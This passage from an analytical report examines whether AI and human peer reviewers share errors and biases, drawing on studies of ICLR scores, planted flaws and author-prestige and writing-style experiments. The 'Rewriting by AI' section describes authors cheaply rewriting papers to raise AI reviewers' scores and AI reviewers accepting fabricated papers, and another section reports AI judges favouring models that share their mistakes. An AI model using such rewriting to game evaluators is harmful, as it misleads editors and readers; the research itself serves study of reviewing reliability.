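The newer models in Baumann and colleagues' study were also lenient, despite instructions to keep "incredibly high standards". Human reviewers gave the 60 papers an average of 4.3, three points below GPT's average. If GPT's score were one of four weighted equally, it would raise a paper's average by about 0.75 points, which an editor could offset by requiring a higher average.

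### Which scores predicted acceptance

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well AI and human scores predicted ICLR's decisions, using reviews actually submitted to the conference. Detection software had classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated, and they counted the rest, including human reviews polished with AI, as human. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 means no predictive value.

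| Papers | Human reviews | AI reviews | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one review of each kind (8,015 papers) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| At least two reviews of each kind (1,850 papers) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Much of the weaker performance of AI scores comes from the smaller number of AI reviews. Most reviews were human, so the human average in the first row usually draws on more scores and is less noisy. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrank from 0.11 to 0.05. Baumann and colleagues instead present the weaker performance as a result of having many reviews from similar models. The comparison is also partly circular, because the people who made the decisions had read these reviews. If they suspected that a review came from a chatbot and ignored it, its score would predict the decision badly even if the review was right.

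The same data allow a second estimate of how far AI and human scores agree, based on many more papers. Among the 1,850 papers, the correlation with acceptance was 0.505 for the average human score, 0.435 for the average AI score and 0.608 for the average of all scores. If the two kinds of review contributed equally to the overall average, and varied equally, the correlation *c* between them must satisfy

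(0.505 + 0.435) / √(2 + 2c) = 0.608

which gives *c* ≈ 0.20. Averages of two reviews agree more than single reviews do, so this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.12 or 0.13 between one AI score and one human score. That is close to the 0.15 from the sample of 60, although the people who submitted AI-generated reviews may have chosen the scores themselves.

### Similar wording

Baumann and colleagues also measured how similar the reviews' text was. They used a language model to turn each review into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content and phrasing, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

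| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, whole review | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Different papers, 60-paper sample | 0.47 | 0.65 (GPT-5.1), 0.55 (Claude) |
| Different papers, all submitted reviews | 0.467 | 0.486 |

Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did. The difference grew when they removed the summaries and lists of strengths, which tend to be formulaic. The models also reused phrases. "How does the method handle" appeared in 22% of Claude's reviews, while no phrase appeared in even 1% of the human reviews sampled.

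The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Both models had the same instructions and fixed format, and their reviews were about three times as long as human ones. The difference was much smaller among reviews submitted to ICLR, whose writers presumably used various models and prompts, and it halved when Baumann and colleagues compared only reviews of similar length. Similar text is also weak evidence of similar error, because two reviews can describe an experiment in almost the same words and disagree about whether it is sound. If a model's reviews all include a question about computing costs, the repetition does not change the ranking of papers.

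### Recommendations at a cardiology journal

A smaller study found the reverse of the pattern at ICLR. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, half of them accepted and half rejected. They generated a review of each with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini and compared the recommendations with those in 77 human reviews. An AI and a human agreed on whether to reject in 87% of pairs, while two humans agreed in 80%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73 for the AI-human pairs and 0.54 for the human pairs.

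Zancanaro and colleagues take this as a sign that an AI reviewer reduces the noise between reviewers. But AI recommendations matched the journal's final decision no more often than human ones did, at 68% for both. If AI and human reviewers had departed from the decision independently, both would have done so on about 10% of pairs. Their rate of agreement implies that both did so on about 26%. Measured against the journal's decision, the error correlation between an AI and a human was therefore about 0.7, compared with about 0.5 between two humans. An AI whose errors overlap that much with a human reviewer's would add very little to a panel.

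The editor's decision is a poor measure of a paper's quality. An editor may reject sound work because it is not new enough or does not suit the journal, and if the AI and human reviewers both favoured it, they appear to have made the same error. All the rejected manuscripts in this study were later published.

Still, true quality alone is unlikely to explain the agreement. If it did, the calculation used for ICLR, with kappa treated as a correlation, implies that two AI reviews would agree at 0.73² / 0.54 = 0.99, making the AI a nearly perfect judge. More plausibly, AI and human reviewers shared some errors, or the high figure is partly due to chance. If the AI had agreed with humans only as often as humans agreed with each other, there would have been just 6 fewer agreements among the 78 pairs.

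The two studies also measured different things. A sample split evenly between accepted and rejected papers leaves out many doubtful cases, which makes agreement easier. The kappa of 0.54 between humans is well above the mean of 0.17 that Bornmann and colleagues found across earlier studies. A choice between rejection and everything else also records less detail than a ten-point score. The AI tools could search the web and might have found a published version of the manuscript. Samples of 60 conference papers and 40 cardiology manuscripts are too small for a journal to determine whether its own error correlation is closer to 0.15 or 0.7.

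### Comparing individual criticisms

Scores and recommendations don't show reviewers' reasons. Kim and colleagues, who found that AI reviewers overlap more than humans do (see the first section), compared reviews one criticism at a time. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. A scientist in the field decided whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and supported by enough evidence. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

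| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but a larger share of their criticisms met all three standards. The rules of the comparison helped raise that share. Kim and colleagues told the models to list at most five significant problems, while human reviewers wrote almost nine points on average, including minor corrections. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI.

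About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. An AI review contained about four criticisms, so roughly one per review was something the humans had missed. Of these unmatched criticisms, 82% were correct and 48% met all three standards.

The AI's criticisms were correct 84% of the time when a human had made the same criticism, and 82% of the time when only an AI had. If AI and human reviewers made independent mistakes, they would seldom make the same false criticism, so a match should be strong evidence that a criticism is right. The small difference may mean that AI and human reviewers sometimes misread papers in the same way. It may also reflect disagreement among the scientists who judged the criticisms. When two of them judged the same criticism, they disagreed about whether it was correct 14% of the time.

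### Why overlap looks small and recovery looks large

Kim and colleagues report two seemingly contradictory measures of how far reviewers raise the same points. By the first, overlap was 21% between two AI reviewers, 5% between an AI and a human, and 3% between two humans. By the second, an AI recovered 27% of a human reviewer's points, and another human recovered 26%.

Recovery is the share of one reviewer's points that match a point in the other's review, while overlap is the share of all possible pairings of points from the two reviews that match. Suppose two human reviewers each make nine points, which gives 81 pairings. If 26% of the first reviewer's points, or about 2.3, each match one of the second's, recovery is 26% but overlap is 2.3 / 81, or about 3%.

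Overlap therefore depends on the length of the reviews. If two reviewers made only four points each, and each raised 26% of the other's points, they would have about one match in 16 pairings, an overlap of about 6.5%. The AI reviews were about that short, so their 21% overlap should be compared with 6.5% rather than 3%. The AIs still overlapped about three times as much as human reviewers would have with equally short reviews. Part of the remaining difference may be because the AIs listed only the problems they considered most important, which several reviewers are likely to notice.

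The 3% figure for overlap between humans is imprecise. There were 65,704 pairings, too many for people to check, so another AI model identified the matches. In a test set, it wrongly labelled about 3% of the non-matching pairings as matches. Kim and colleagues corrected for this, but the confidence interval still runs from 0% to 8%.

Recovery is a better measure of what an author or editor loses when an AI replaces a human reviewer, and by this measure they lose little. An AI also commented on 64% of the passages, figures or claims that a human reviewer had criticised, compared with 44% for another human, but the AI often found a different fault.

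### Mistakes that AI reviewers have in common

The scientists' written comments suggest which weaknesses the AI models share. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses into 16 recurring types that they did not see in human reviews. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper because outsiders could not reproduce its analysis. The scientist who judged this criticism explained that particle physics collaborations keep the necessary files internally and that nobody expects the authors to publish them. Another 37 comments concerned information that the AI wrongly called missing from the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air quality for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to that correction.

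Specialist reviewers rarely make such mistakes, so an editor who has a human report and an AI report can often use one to correct the other. This supports what the ICLR scores suggest, that AI and human reviewers' errors are only weakly correlated. A second AI report is much less likely to expose the mistake. If both models lack the same knowledge of a field, both will criticise its papers for following normal practice, and the editor will see two reports that agree and appear to be independent.

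The comments do not show how often this happens. Kim and colleagues did not report whether the criticisms the AIs shared were wrong more or less often than the others.

### Why better reviews can still share errors

King and Worthington provide the strongest evidence that AI reviews are now better than human ones. They used 124 draft papers by university faculty and 134 reviews by paid experts. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, once with only the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a more detailed prompt and web access. GPT-5.5 compared the reviews with their authorship hidden. It ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect judged, and former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred the AI reviews. King and Worthington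 report that the AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones and no invented sources.

That last result differs from Kim and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human. Opus 4.8 is a newer model, and drafts without large supplementary files may be easier to read accurately than *Nature*-family papers with code and data. Older comparisons also disagree. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

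Even if AI reviews are better in every respect, their errors may coincide with other reviewers' errors. King and Worthington compared single reviews, so their study does not show whether the AI's remaining mistakes were on the same papers as the humans' mistakes. They also asked reviewers to help improve a draft rather than judge whether a journal should publish it, and a review can make excellent suggestions while still rating the paper too highly.

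In the cardiology study, editors who did not know the source of the reviews gave the AI reviews an average of 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. But the AI's recommendations matched the journal's decisions no more often than the human reviewers' did.

If the AI's verdicts are also of higher quality, overlap does less harm, because a more accurate AI has a higher break-even correlation. But to rely on this, a journal would need evidence of how accurate the AI's scores are, which comparisons of written comments do not provide.

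Using an AI judge adds a related difficulty. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Struber and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company than the AI reviewer and tested whether rewriting human reviews in the AI's style changed the result. These precautions guard against a preference for familiar prose, but they help less if Claude and GPT make the same mistake about a method, because the judge would then count a mistaken criticism as correct. The editors' judgments are a more independent check, since editors are less likely to share the models' gaps in knowledge.

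### What a second and third AI would add

Two further studies support Spiro's and Kohli's finding that different models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and two co-authors compared more than 350 models on two sets of test questions and on screening job applicants. On one set, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

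Neither study involved peer review, and a paper's merit is often debatable, unlike the answer to a test question. But the ICLR scores fit the same pattern. If only the AIs share errors, as in the first row of the table of assumptions, the correlation between two models' errors is 0.39, which happens to match the figure Kohli found when nine models classified sentences.

The next table uses that first row to compare adding AI reviewers with adding human ones. It assumes that a journal accepts half of its submissions, starts with three human reviewers and weights all scores equally. Wrong decisions are more common than in earlier examples because ICLR reviewers agree less than reviewers at most journals.

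| Reviewers added to three humans | Wrong decisions if they are AIs | Wrong decisions if they are humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| One | 28.1% | 28.4% |
| Two | 27.2% | 26.6% |
| Three | 27.1% | 25.2% |

Adding one AI reviewer helps slightly more than adding a fourth human. Adding a second AI helps about half as much as adding a fifth human, and a third AI adds almost nothing. A journal that wants several AI reports would do better to give each one a different task than to ask three models for the same overall verdict.

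The result depends on the AIs being no better than a single human at judging quality. If their agreement came entirely from true quality, as in the second row of the table of assumptions, they would be much more accurate than any human reviewer, and the journal should rely mainly on them. A second AI would also be valuable, because the models' errors would be independent. King and Worthington's results make that possibility harder to dismiss than it was a year ago, but the evidence of correlated errors on other tasks counts against it.

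Kim and colleagues combined the reviews they had collected for 53 of the papers to simulate panels with different mixes of human and AI reviewers. They then counted the correct, significant and well-supported points that only one panel member had raised. Panels of three humans and panels of two humans and one AI both produced 3.9 such points per paper. Panels of one human and two AIs produced 3.5, and panels of three AIs produced 1.8.

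This count penalizes panels whose members agree. If all three AIs notice the same fatal flaw, it adds nothing to the total, although it may be the most important point in any of the reviews. With repeats included, three AIs made 7.5 useful points per paper and three humans made 11.2. The limit of five points per AI review accounts for part of that difference.

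## Whether AI and human reviewers miss the same flaws and share the same biases

Researchers can test reviewers without knowing a manuscript's true quality by altering the manuscript themselves. They can plant a mistake and see which reviewers fail to mention it, or change only the author's name and treat any systematic change in the verdicts as bias. The 2026 planted-mistake experiments described below tested only AI reviewers, so the comparison with human reviewers has to draw on separate studies.

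### How often AI reviewers find planted flaws

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 mistakes in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The mistakes were misreported citations, wrong numbers, wrong mathematics, and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the paper, each in subtle, clear and blatant versions. The AI reviewers received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or long instructions on what to check. A panel of three AI models then judged which mistakes each review had found.

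| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | – | 70.6% | – | 76.7% |

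Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, checks equations and numbers with software, and downloads the cited papers. Downloading the papers helped most in astrophysics, where Skepthical found 47% of the misreported citations and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, several models did at least as well as Skepthical without opening the cited papers, probably because their training data already included the literature.

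For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections to unaltered copies were clearly wrong. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven systems, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not check how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were correct. An editor could easily overlook the important comments in a list that long.

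These rates depend heavily on how hard the planted errors are to find. Litvak's first set was too easy to reveal differences between the models, so later versions included errors made by deleting information. AI models also proposed many of the errors in these experiments, and may have favoured kinds that other models recognise. In *SciReview*, another benchmark, experts in each field plant the errors instead.

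Weaker models find far fewer errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR manuscripts and had two older models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when instructed to cross-check each manuscript's claims. Giving the models the figures made them miss more errors, and half of the reviews written without the figures described figures anyway.

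### How often people find them

Human reviewers also miss most planted errors. In an experiment at the medical journal *BMJ* (Schroter et al., 2008), reviewers found on average 2.6 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper they received. If three such reviewers missed errors independently, together they would find about 64%.

That looks similar to the performance of the better AI systems, but the comparison is loose. The errors in the *BMJ* study were mainly weaknesses in the design and reporting of a clinical trial, while many of the errors Zubeldia and colleagues studied were wrong numbers or equations that a computer can check. Human reviewers may also notice a small mistake and decide not to mention it.

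### Why detection rates do not show overlap

Suppose a journal plants 100 flaws. An AI reviewer finds 60 and a human reviewer finds 30. To learn whether they miss the same ones, the journal has to compare them flaw by flaw. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | AI finds it | AI misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human finds it | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Human misses it | 38 | 32 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

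If the misses were independent, both reviewers would miss 70% × 40% = 28 flaws. They actually miss 32, so their misses overlap slightly. The correlation between their misses is

(0.32 − 0.70 × 0.40) / √(0.70 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.60) = 0.18

Unlike a score correlation, this figure contains no agreement about true quality. Every flaw is real, so every miss is an error.

The same detection rates are compatible with very different amounts of overlap:

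| Pattern | Both find | Only AI finds | Only human finds | Both miss | Correlation of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | −0.80 |
| Independent | 18 | 42 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| The example above | 22 | 38 | 8 | 32 | 0.18 |
| AI finds everything the human finds | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0.53 |

In every row, the AI finds at least 30 flaws that the human misses. The number that only the human finds ranges from 0 to 30. At these detection rates, the overlap between their lists matters most to a journal that already has an AI report and wants to know what a human reviewer would add.

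Some overlap arises because certain flaws are harder to find. Suppose half of the 100 flaws are obvious and half are subtle. The AI finds 80% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones, while the human finds 50% and 10%. If their misses are independent within each half, the totals match those in the example. A correlation of 0.18 would then reflect differences in difficulty, and would not mean that the AI and the human had the same gaps in knowledge.

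### What the experiments reveal about joint misses

The experiments by Zubeldia and colleagues, Litvak and Alharbi can't fill in the table, because no human reviewers were given the altered papers. They provide the AI's total, and the *BMJ* experiment provides a human total from different papers. *Tampered ML* (2026) uses a format that would suit both AI and human reviewers. It pairs an original experimental design with a version containing one harmful change, and tests whether a model can judge the effect of that change. A journal could give the same pairs to its reviewers and count the pairs that the model and the reviewers each get wrong.

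Ordinary reviews provide indirect evidence. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) sorted comments by topic and found that AI reviewers focused on concrete problems, such as errors in claims, experiments and formal mathematics, while human reviewers focused on more abstract concerns. This fits the low overlap between individual criticisms described in the previous section, and suggests that humans find some flaws that AI reviewers miss. But a reviewer who doesn't mention a wrong number may have seen it and thought it trivial, so the correlation between misses could be higher or lower than the comments imply.

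AI and human reviewers will almost inevitably both miss some flaws, because the manuscript alone doesn't reveal them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an audit that looked for hidden methodological failures in AI-produced research. With only the manuscript, auditors were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing on a balanced set of cases. With the files from the research process as well, they were right 81.5% of the time. A human reviewer who receives only the manuscript lacks the same information, so a journal could reduce the number of flaws that both miss by giving at least one reviewer, human or AI, the code and data.

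Pairs of AI reviewers have been easier to study. Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between the sets of astrophysics mistakes that different systems caught. The correlation was 0.27 for Skepthical and Claude Code with long instructions, which implies that together they would find about 83% of the mistakes, compared with 71% for Skepthical alone. On citations and numbers, their correlation was only about 0.04. This is much lower than the error correlations between models in earlier sections, probably because the two systems use different tools as well as different prompts.

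Litvak's results also show that combining AI reviewers helps, but less than it would if they missed errors independently. All eleven systems together found 93 of the 100 errors. If the best system from each of the five suppliers had missed errors independently, those five would have found about 98. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about this, but did not test whether human reviewers do.

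### Finding a flaw without lowering the score

An AI can find a flaw and still give the paper almost the same score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in each of 60 papers. Claude models quoted the wrong numbers in their reviews but lowered their scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For the two smaller models, the drop was smaller than the difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper.

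Five wrong numbers may not deserve a large penalty, but if an AI deducted similarly little for a serious flaw, its report would be useful and its score misleading. Suppose a flaw should lower a paper's score by four points out of ten. Three human reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding it, and deduct four points when they do. An AI has a 60% chance of finding it, and deducts either four points or only 0.35 when it does. All misses are independent.

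| Panel | Chance that at least one report mentions the flaw | Average deduction from the panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 66% | 1.20 points |
| With an AI that deducts 4 points | 86% | 1.50 points |
| With an AI that deducts 0.35 points | 86% | 0.95 points |

In the last row, the editor is much more likely to hear about the flaw, but the average score reflects it less than before. This AI therefore helps editors who read the reports and hurts those who rely on average scores.

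Human reviewers' verdicts appear to be more closely related to the flaws they notice than AI reviewers' verdicts are. In the *BMJ* experiment, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed that the trial's randomisation was biased, compared with under 40% of the others. Noticing the flaw may have led reviewers to recommend rejection, or the reviewers who read most carefully may also have been the strictest.

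Tests with planted flaws also leave out much of what editors consider. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), on finance and accounting, argues that most submitted papers are correct and that decisions often depend on the papers' importance. For 41 accounting papers, an AI's scores for correctness predicted publication in a leading journal within two years, but its scores for originality and significance did not. Human referees also find importance hard to judge and disagree widely about it. AI and human reviewers can both judge importance poorly without misjudging the same papers, and planted errors cannot show whether their misjudgments overlap.

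### Author prestige

The best evidence of prestige bias among human reviewers comes from experiments that change only the names on a paper. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers when only the laureate's name appeared, 48% when no names appeared, and 65% when only the little-known author's name appeared.

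Tomkins and colleagues (2017) found the same tendency across a whole computer-science conference, WSDM. Two of the four reviewers of each submission saw the authors' names. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 1.6 for papers by famous authors and for papers from top universities, and by 2.1 for papers from top companies.

AI reviewers show less affiliation bias than human reviewers in recent tests. Alharbi gave two models the same papers with no authors listed, with authors at highly ranked institutions, or with authors at invented minor ones. One model's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and the other's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, found no significant effect of affiliation in five models, although two came close to the usual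 threshold for significance. They also describe an earlier test in which affiliation changed an AI's acceptance rate by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points in previous reports on human reviewers.

However, the models in these tests were poor judges of papers. When given only the text, Alharbi's models gave clear rejections and clear acceptances almost the same average score. Shen and colleagues tested whether models could identify which quarter of a journal ranking a paper came from, and the best were right 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A model that barely separates good papers from bad ones may not respond to who wrote them either, so a more accurate model could still have the bias. Alharbi also cites earlier evaluations that did find an affiliation bias in AI reviewers.

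*Justice in Judgment* (2025) counted how often an AI's decision flipped when the prompt included an author's name and affiliation. AI decisions can also flip by chance, so a high count alone is not evidence of bias. More flips in one direction than in the other would suggest bias, and the paper reports the two directions separately.

If an AI ignores prestige, giving it one of four equal votes reduces the human bias by a quarter. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, the gap in rejection rates between the two authors was 42 percentage points. Across a panel of three such reviewers and an AI, the gap would be about 32 points. Removing the names would reduce the bias more, but reviewers can sometimes guess who wrote a paper. A journal can always give the AI a copy without names, acknowledgements or references, as Alharbi did.

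### Language and confidence

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers share the language penalty in the earlier examples. Besides the experiment in which identical content received lower ratings in non-native-like English, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the journal *Stroke* in which submissions from countries where English is not the main language received lower priority scores and were less likely to be accepted, even after adjustment for other differences.

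Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers behave the same way. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR papers in styles typical of native and non-native academic English, without adding grammatical errors. They also made confident versions, with wording such as "demonstrates", and hedged versions, with wording such as "appears to suggest". Six AI models then reviewed each version separately.

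| AI reviewer | Native style scored higher / lower than non-native | Confident style scored higher / lower than hedged | Average score, confident / hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 20% / 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 40% / 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 36% / 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma3 | 24% / 19% | 52% / 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% / 17% | 36% / 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
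| GLM4.7 | 37% / 34% | 55% / 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

None of the six models had a significant preference for native or non-native style, but all of them preferred confident writing to hedged writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version.

The models showed no preference for native style, but the test could probably have detected one. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style, all three strongly preferred the native versions. However, real manuscripts by non-native speakers may contain grammatical errors, which AI reviewers could react to.

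If the result holds for real manuscripts, an AI reviewer would help most on papers that human reviewers treat unfairly, as the unprejudiced AI does in the earlier language example.

The models mainly penalized heavy hedging rather than rewarding confidence. All six scored the hedged versions significantly lower than the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly higher. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, so few real papers would receive the full penalty. A reviewer might also reasonably infer from hedging that the authors doubt their evidence. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked that the rewriting preserved the content, but the hedged versions scored lowest on their measure of factual consistency.

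There is less evidence about how human reviewers respond to confident writing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a simulated peer-review experiment that found a modest association between writing style in general and recommendations. Human reviewers may share the AI's preference for confident writing, but this evidence cannot establish how strongly.

### Rewriting by AI

Authors can cheaply exploit AI reviewers' response to style. Baumann and colleagues had two GPT models rewrite 60 ICLR papers without new experiments, for about $0.25 each. They tested all 24 combinations of the two models, four prompts and three AI reviewers. On average, the rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale.

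The rewriting models also received an AI review of the original paper, so they could address its criticisms. Most of their changes were stylistic. They added emphatic words such as "robust" and "strong", but also hedging words such as "may" and "suggests". Added hedging lowered scores in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment, so the gain probably came from the emphasis or from addressing the earlier review. Some edits also added interpretations that the results did not support.

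If an AI reviewer had one of four equal votes, a 0.45-point gain in its score would raise the paper's average by about 0.11 points. If the three human reviewers had also read the AI report and given it a weight of 0.5, the average would rise by 0.28 points. If only some authors rewrote their papers, those papers would move ahead of equally good ones, but the ranking would stay the same if all authors did so and gained equally.

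Baumann and colleagues did not show the rewritten papers to human reviewers, so people might have preferred them too. They argue that the AI's response is more dangerous because one rewriting strategy works on several AI models at once, while a trick that persuades one human reviewer may not persuade the next. The trick is likely to fail on the next reviewer if it appeals to a personal taste, but less likely to fail if it appeals to a taste that reviewers share, such as a liking for well-known names.

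Authors could also exploit weaknesses other than style. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites tests in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in the setting most favourable to the deception.

### Papers written with AI

An AI reviewer might also favour papers written with AI, but the evidence is less clear. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examined whether AI-aided reviews at ICLR were more lenient towards AI-aided papers. The averages suggested they were, but the papers were not comparable. Inexperienced authors may use AI more often and also write weaker papers, and research areas differ in how much authors use AI and how generously reviewers score.

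AI-aided reviews can appear to favour AI-aided papers when they are only more lenient toward weak ones. Suppose they add one point to the score of every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 60% of AI-aided papers are weak, compared with 40% of other papers, the reviews will add an average of 0.6 points to AI-aided papers and 0.4 to the others, even though equally weak papers get the same increase whether or not they are AI-aided.

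Baumann and colleagues' rewriting experiment avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same paper. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores for the rewritten version more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues consider consistent with models preferring their own writing. But both rewriting models were GPT models, so it remains possible that GPT reviewers respond more to any rewriting. Adding Claude as a rewriter would help separate the two explanations.

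### Which biases are shared

| Feature | Human reviewers | AI reviewers | Most likely group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestigious author | Strong preference in experiments | Little or none in recent tests, some in older ones | Mainly human, possibly shared |
| Native-like English | Preference in limited evidence | No significant preference | Human only |
| Confident wording | Modest association with style in general | Preference in all six models | Mainly AI, possibly shared |
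| Rewriting by AI | Not tested by Baumann and colleagues | Scores 0.45 points higher | AI, with people untested |
| Paper written with AI | Unclear | Apparent preference, possibly spurious | Unresolved |

None of these is yet a clear case of a bias that AI and human reviewers share to the same degree. That is encouraging for a journal that adds an AI review, but these experiments covered only a few features that are easy to change. A preference for fashionable topics or positive results would be harder to test, because changing the topic or the result also changes the science. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026), for example, examines whether reviewers are biased against language-technology papers that study languages other than English, a bias that hiding the authors' names would not prevent.

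If the human reviewers have an average bias of *h* points, the AI has a bias of *a* points, and the editor gives the AI a weight of *v*, the combined score has a bias of

(1 − v)h + va

If three human reviewers and one AI reviewer have equal weight, a two-point bias that only the humans have shifts the average score by 1.5 points, and one that only the AI has shifts it by 0.5 points. If all four have the same two-point bias, the average shifts by the full two points. If the AI instead has a two-point bias in the opposite direction from the humans, the average shifts by one point in the humans' direction.

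Of the three kinds of bias, only a shared one makes the AI's errors overlap with the human reviewers'. A bias found only in the AI still makes it less accurate, so the editor should give its review less weight.

### Why an AI might inherit human tastes

A simple model of training explains how an AI could acquire the biases that reviewers have in common. Suppose each human score is the sum of three parts: the paper's true quality, a bias that all reviewers share, and the private error of one reviewer. A developer trains a model to predict these scores with the smallest possible squared error. The best prediction is the average score that reviewers would give to such a paper. Private errors cancel in that average, but the shared bias remains:

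best prediction = true quality + shared bias

A model trained on many reviewers' scores can be less noisy than any one reviewer but still as biased as the group. If reviewers take two points off papers whose English seems non-native, a model that predicts their scores perfectly will also take off two points. Training it on more such reviews would make it learn the penalty more precisely.

General-purpose models learn from review scores and also from published papers, which reviewers and editors have already selected. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that the published literature contains too few failures for AI reviewers to learn what flawed work looks like. It proposes an experiment in which some AI reviewers would see examples of failed research before reviewing, but reports no results.

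Training on reviews can also teach a model to write like a reviewer without teaching it to find mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues tested OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. It found 1.1% of the planted mistakes in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, the field it had trained on. Its small size may explain much of this failure, so the result does not prove that the reviews were bad training data.

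The weak response to native-like English suggests that models do not share every human preference. Developers may have trained them not to judge people by their background, but done nothing similar for cautious wording. Of the six models Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed most closely with human scores, more closely than human reviewers agreed with each other. It also had the strongest preference for confident writing, with seven times as many papers scoring higher in the confident version as in the hedged one. A journal should therefore be wary of choosing an AI only because its scores match those of human reviewers.

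## What happened when conferences let reviewers use AI

Machine-learning conferences have tried AI on live submissions at a much larger scale than journals have, and some assigned it at random. The organisers mostly wanted to know whether AI changed scores, decisions or the quality of reviews. None of these trials was designed to measure the correlation between reviewers' errors, although the published results put some limits on it.

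### Early evidence of higher scores

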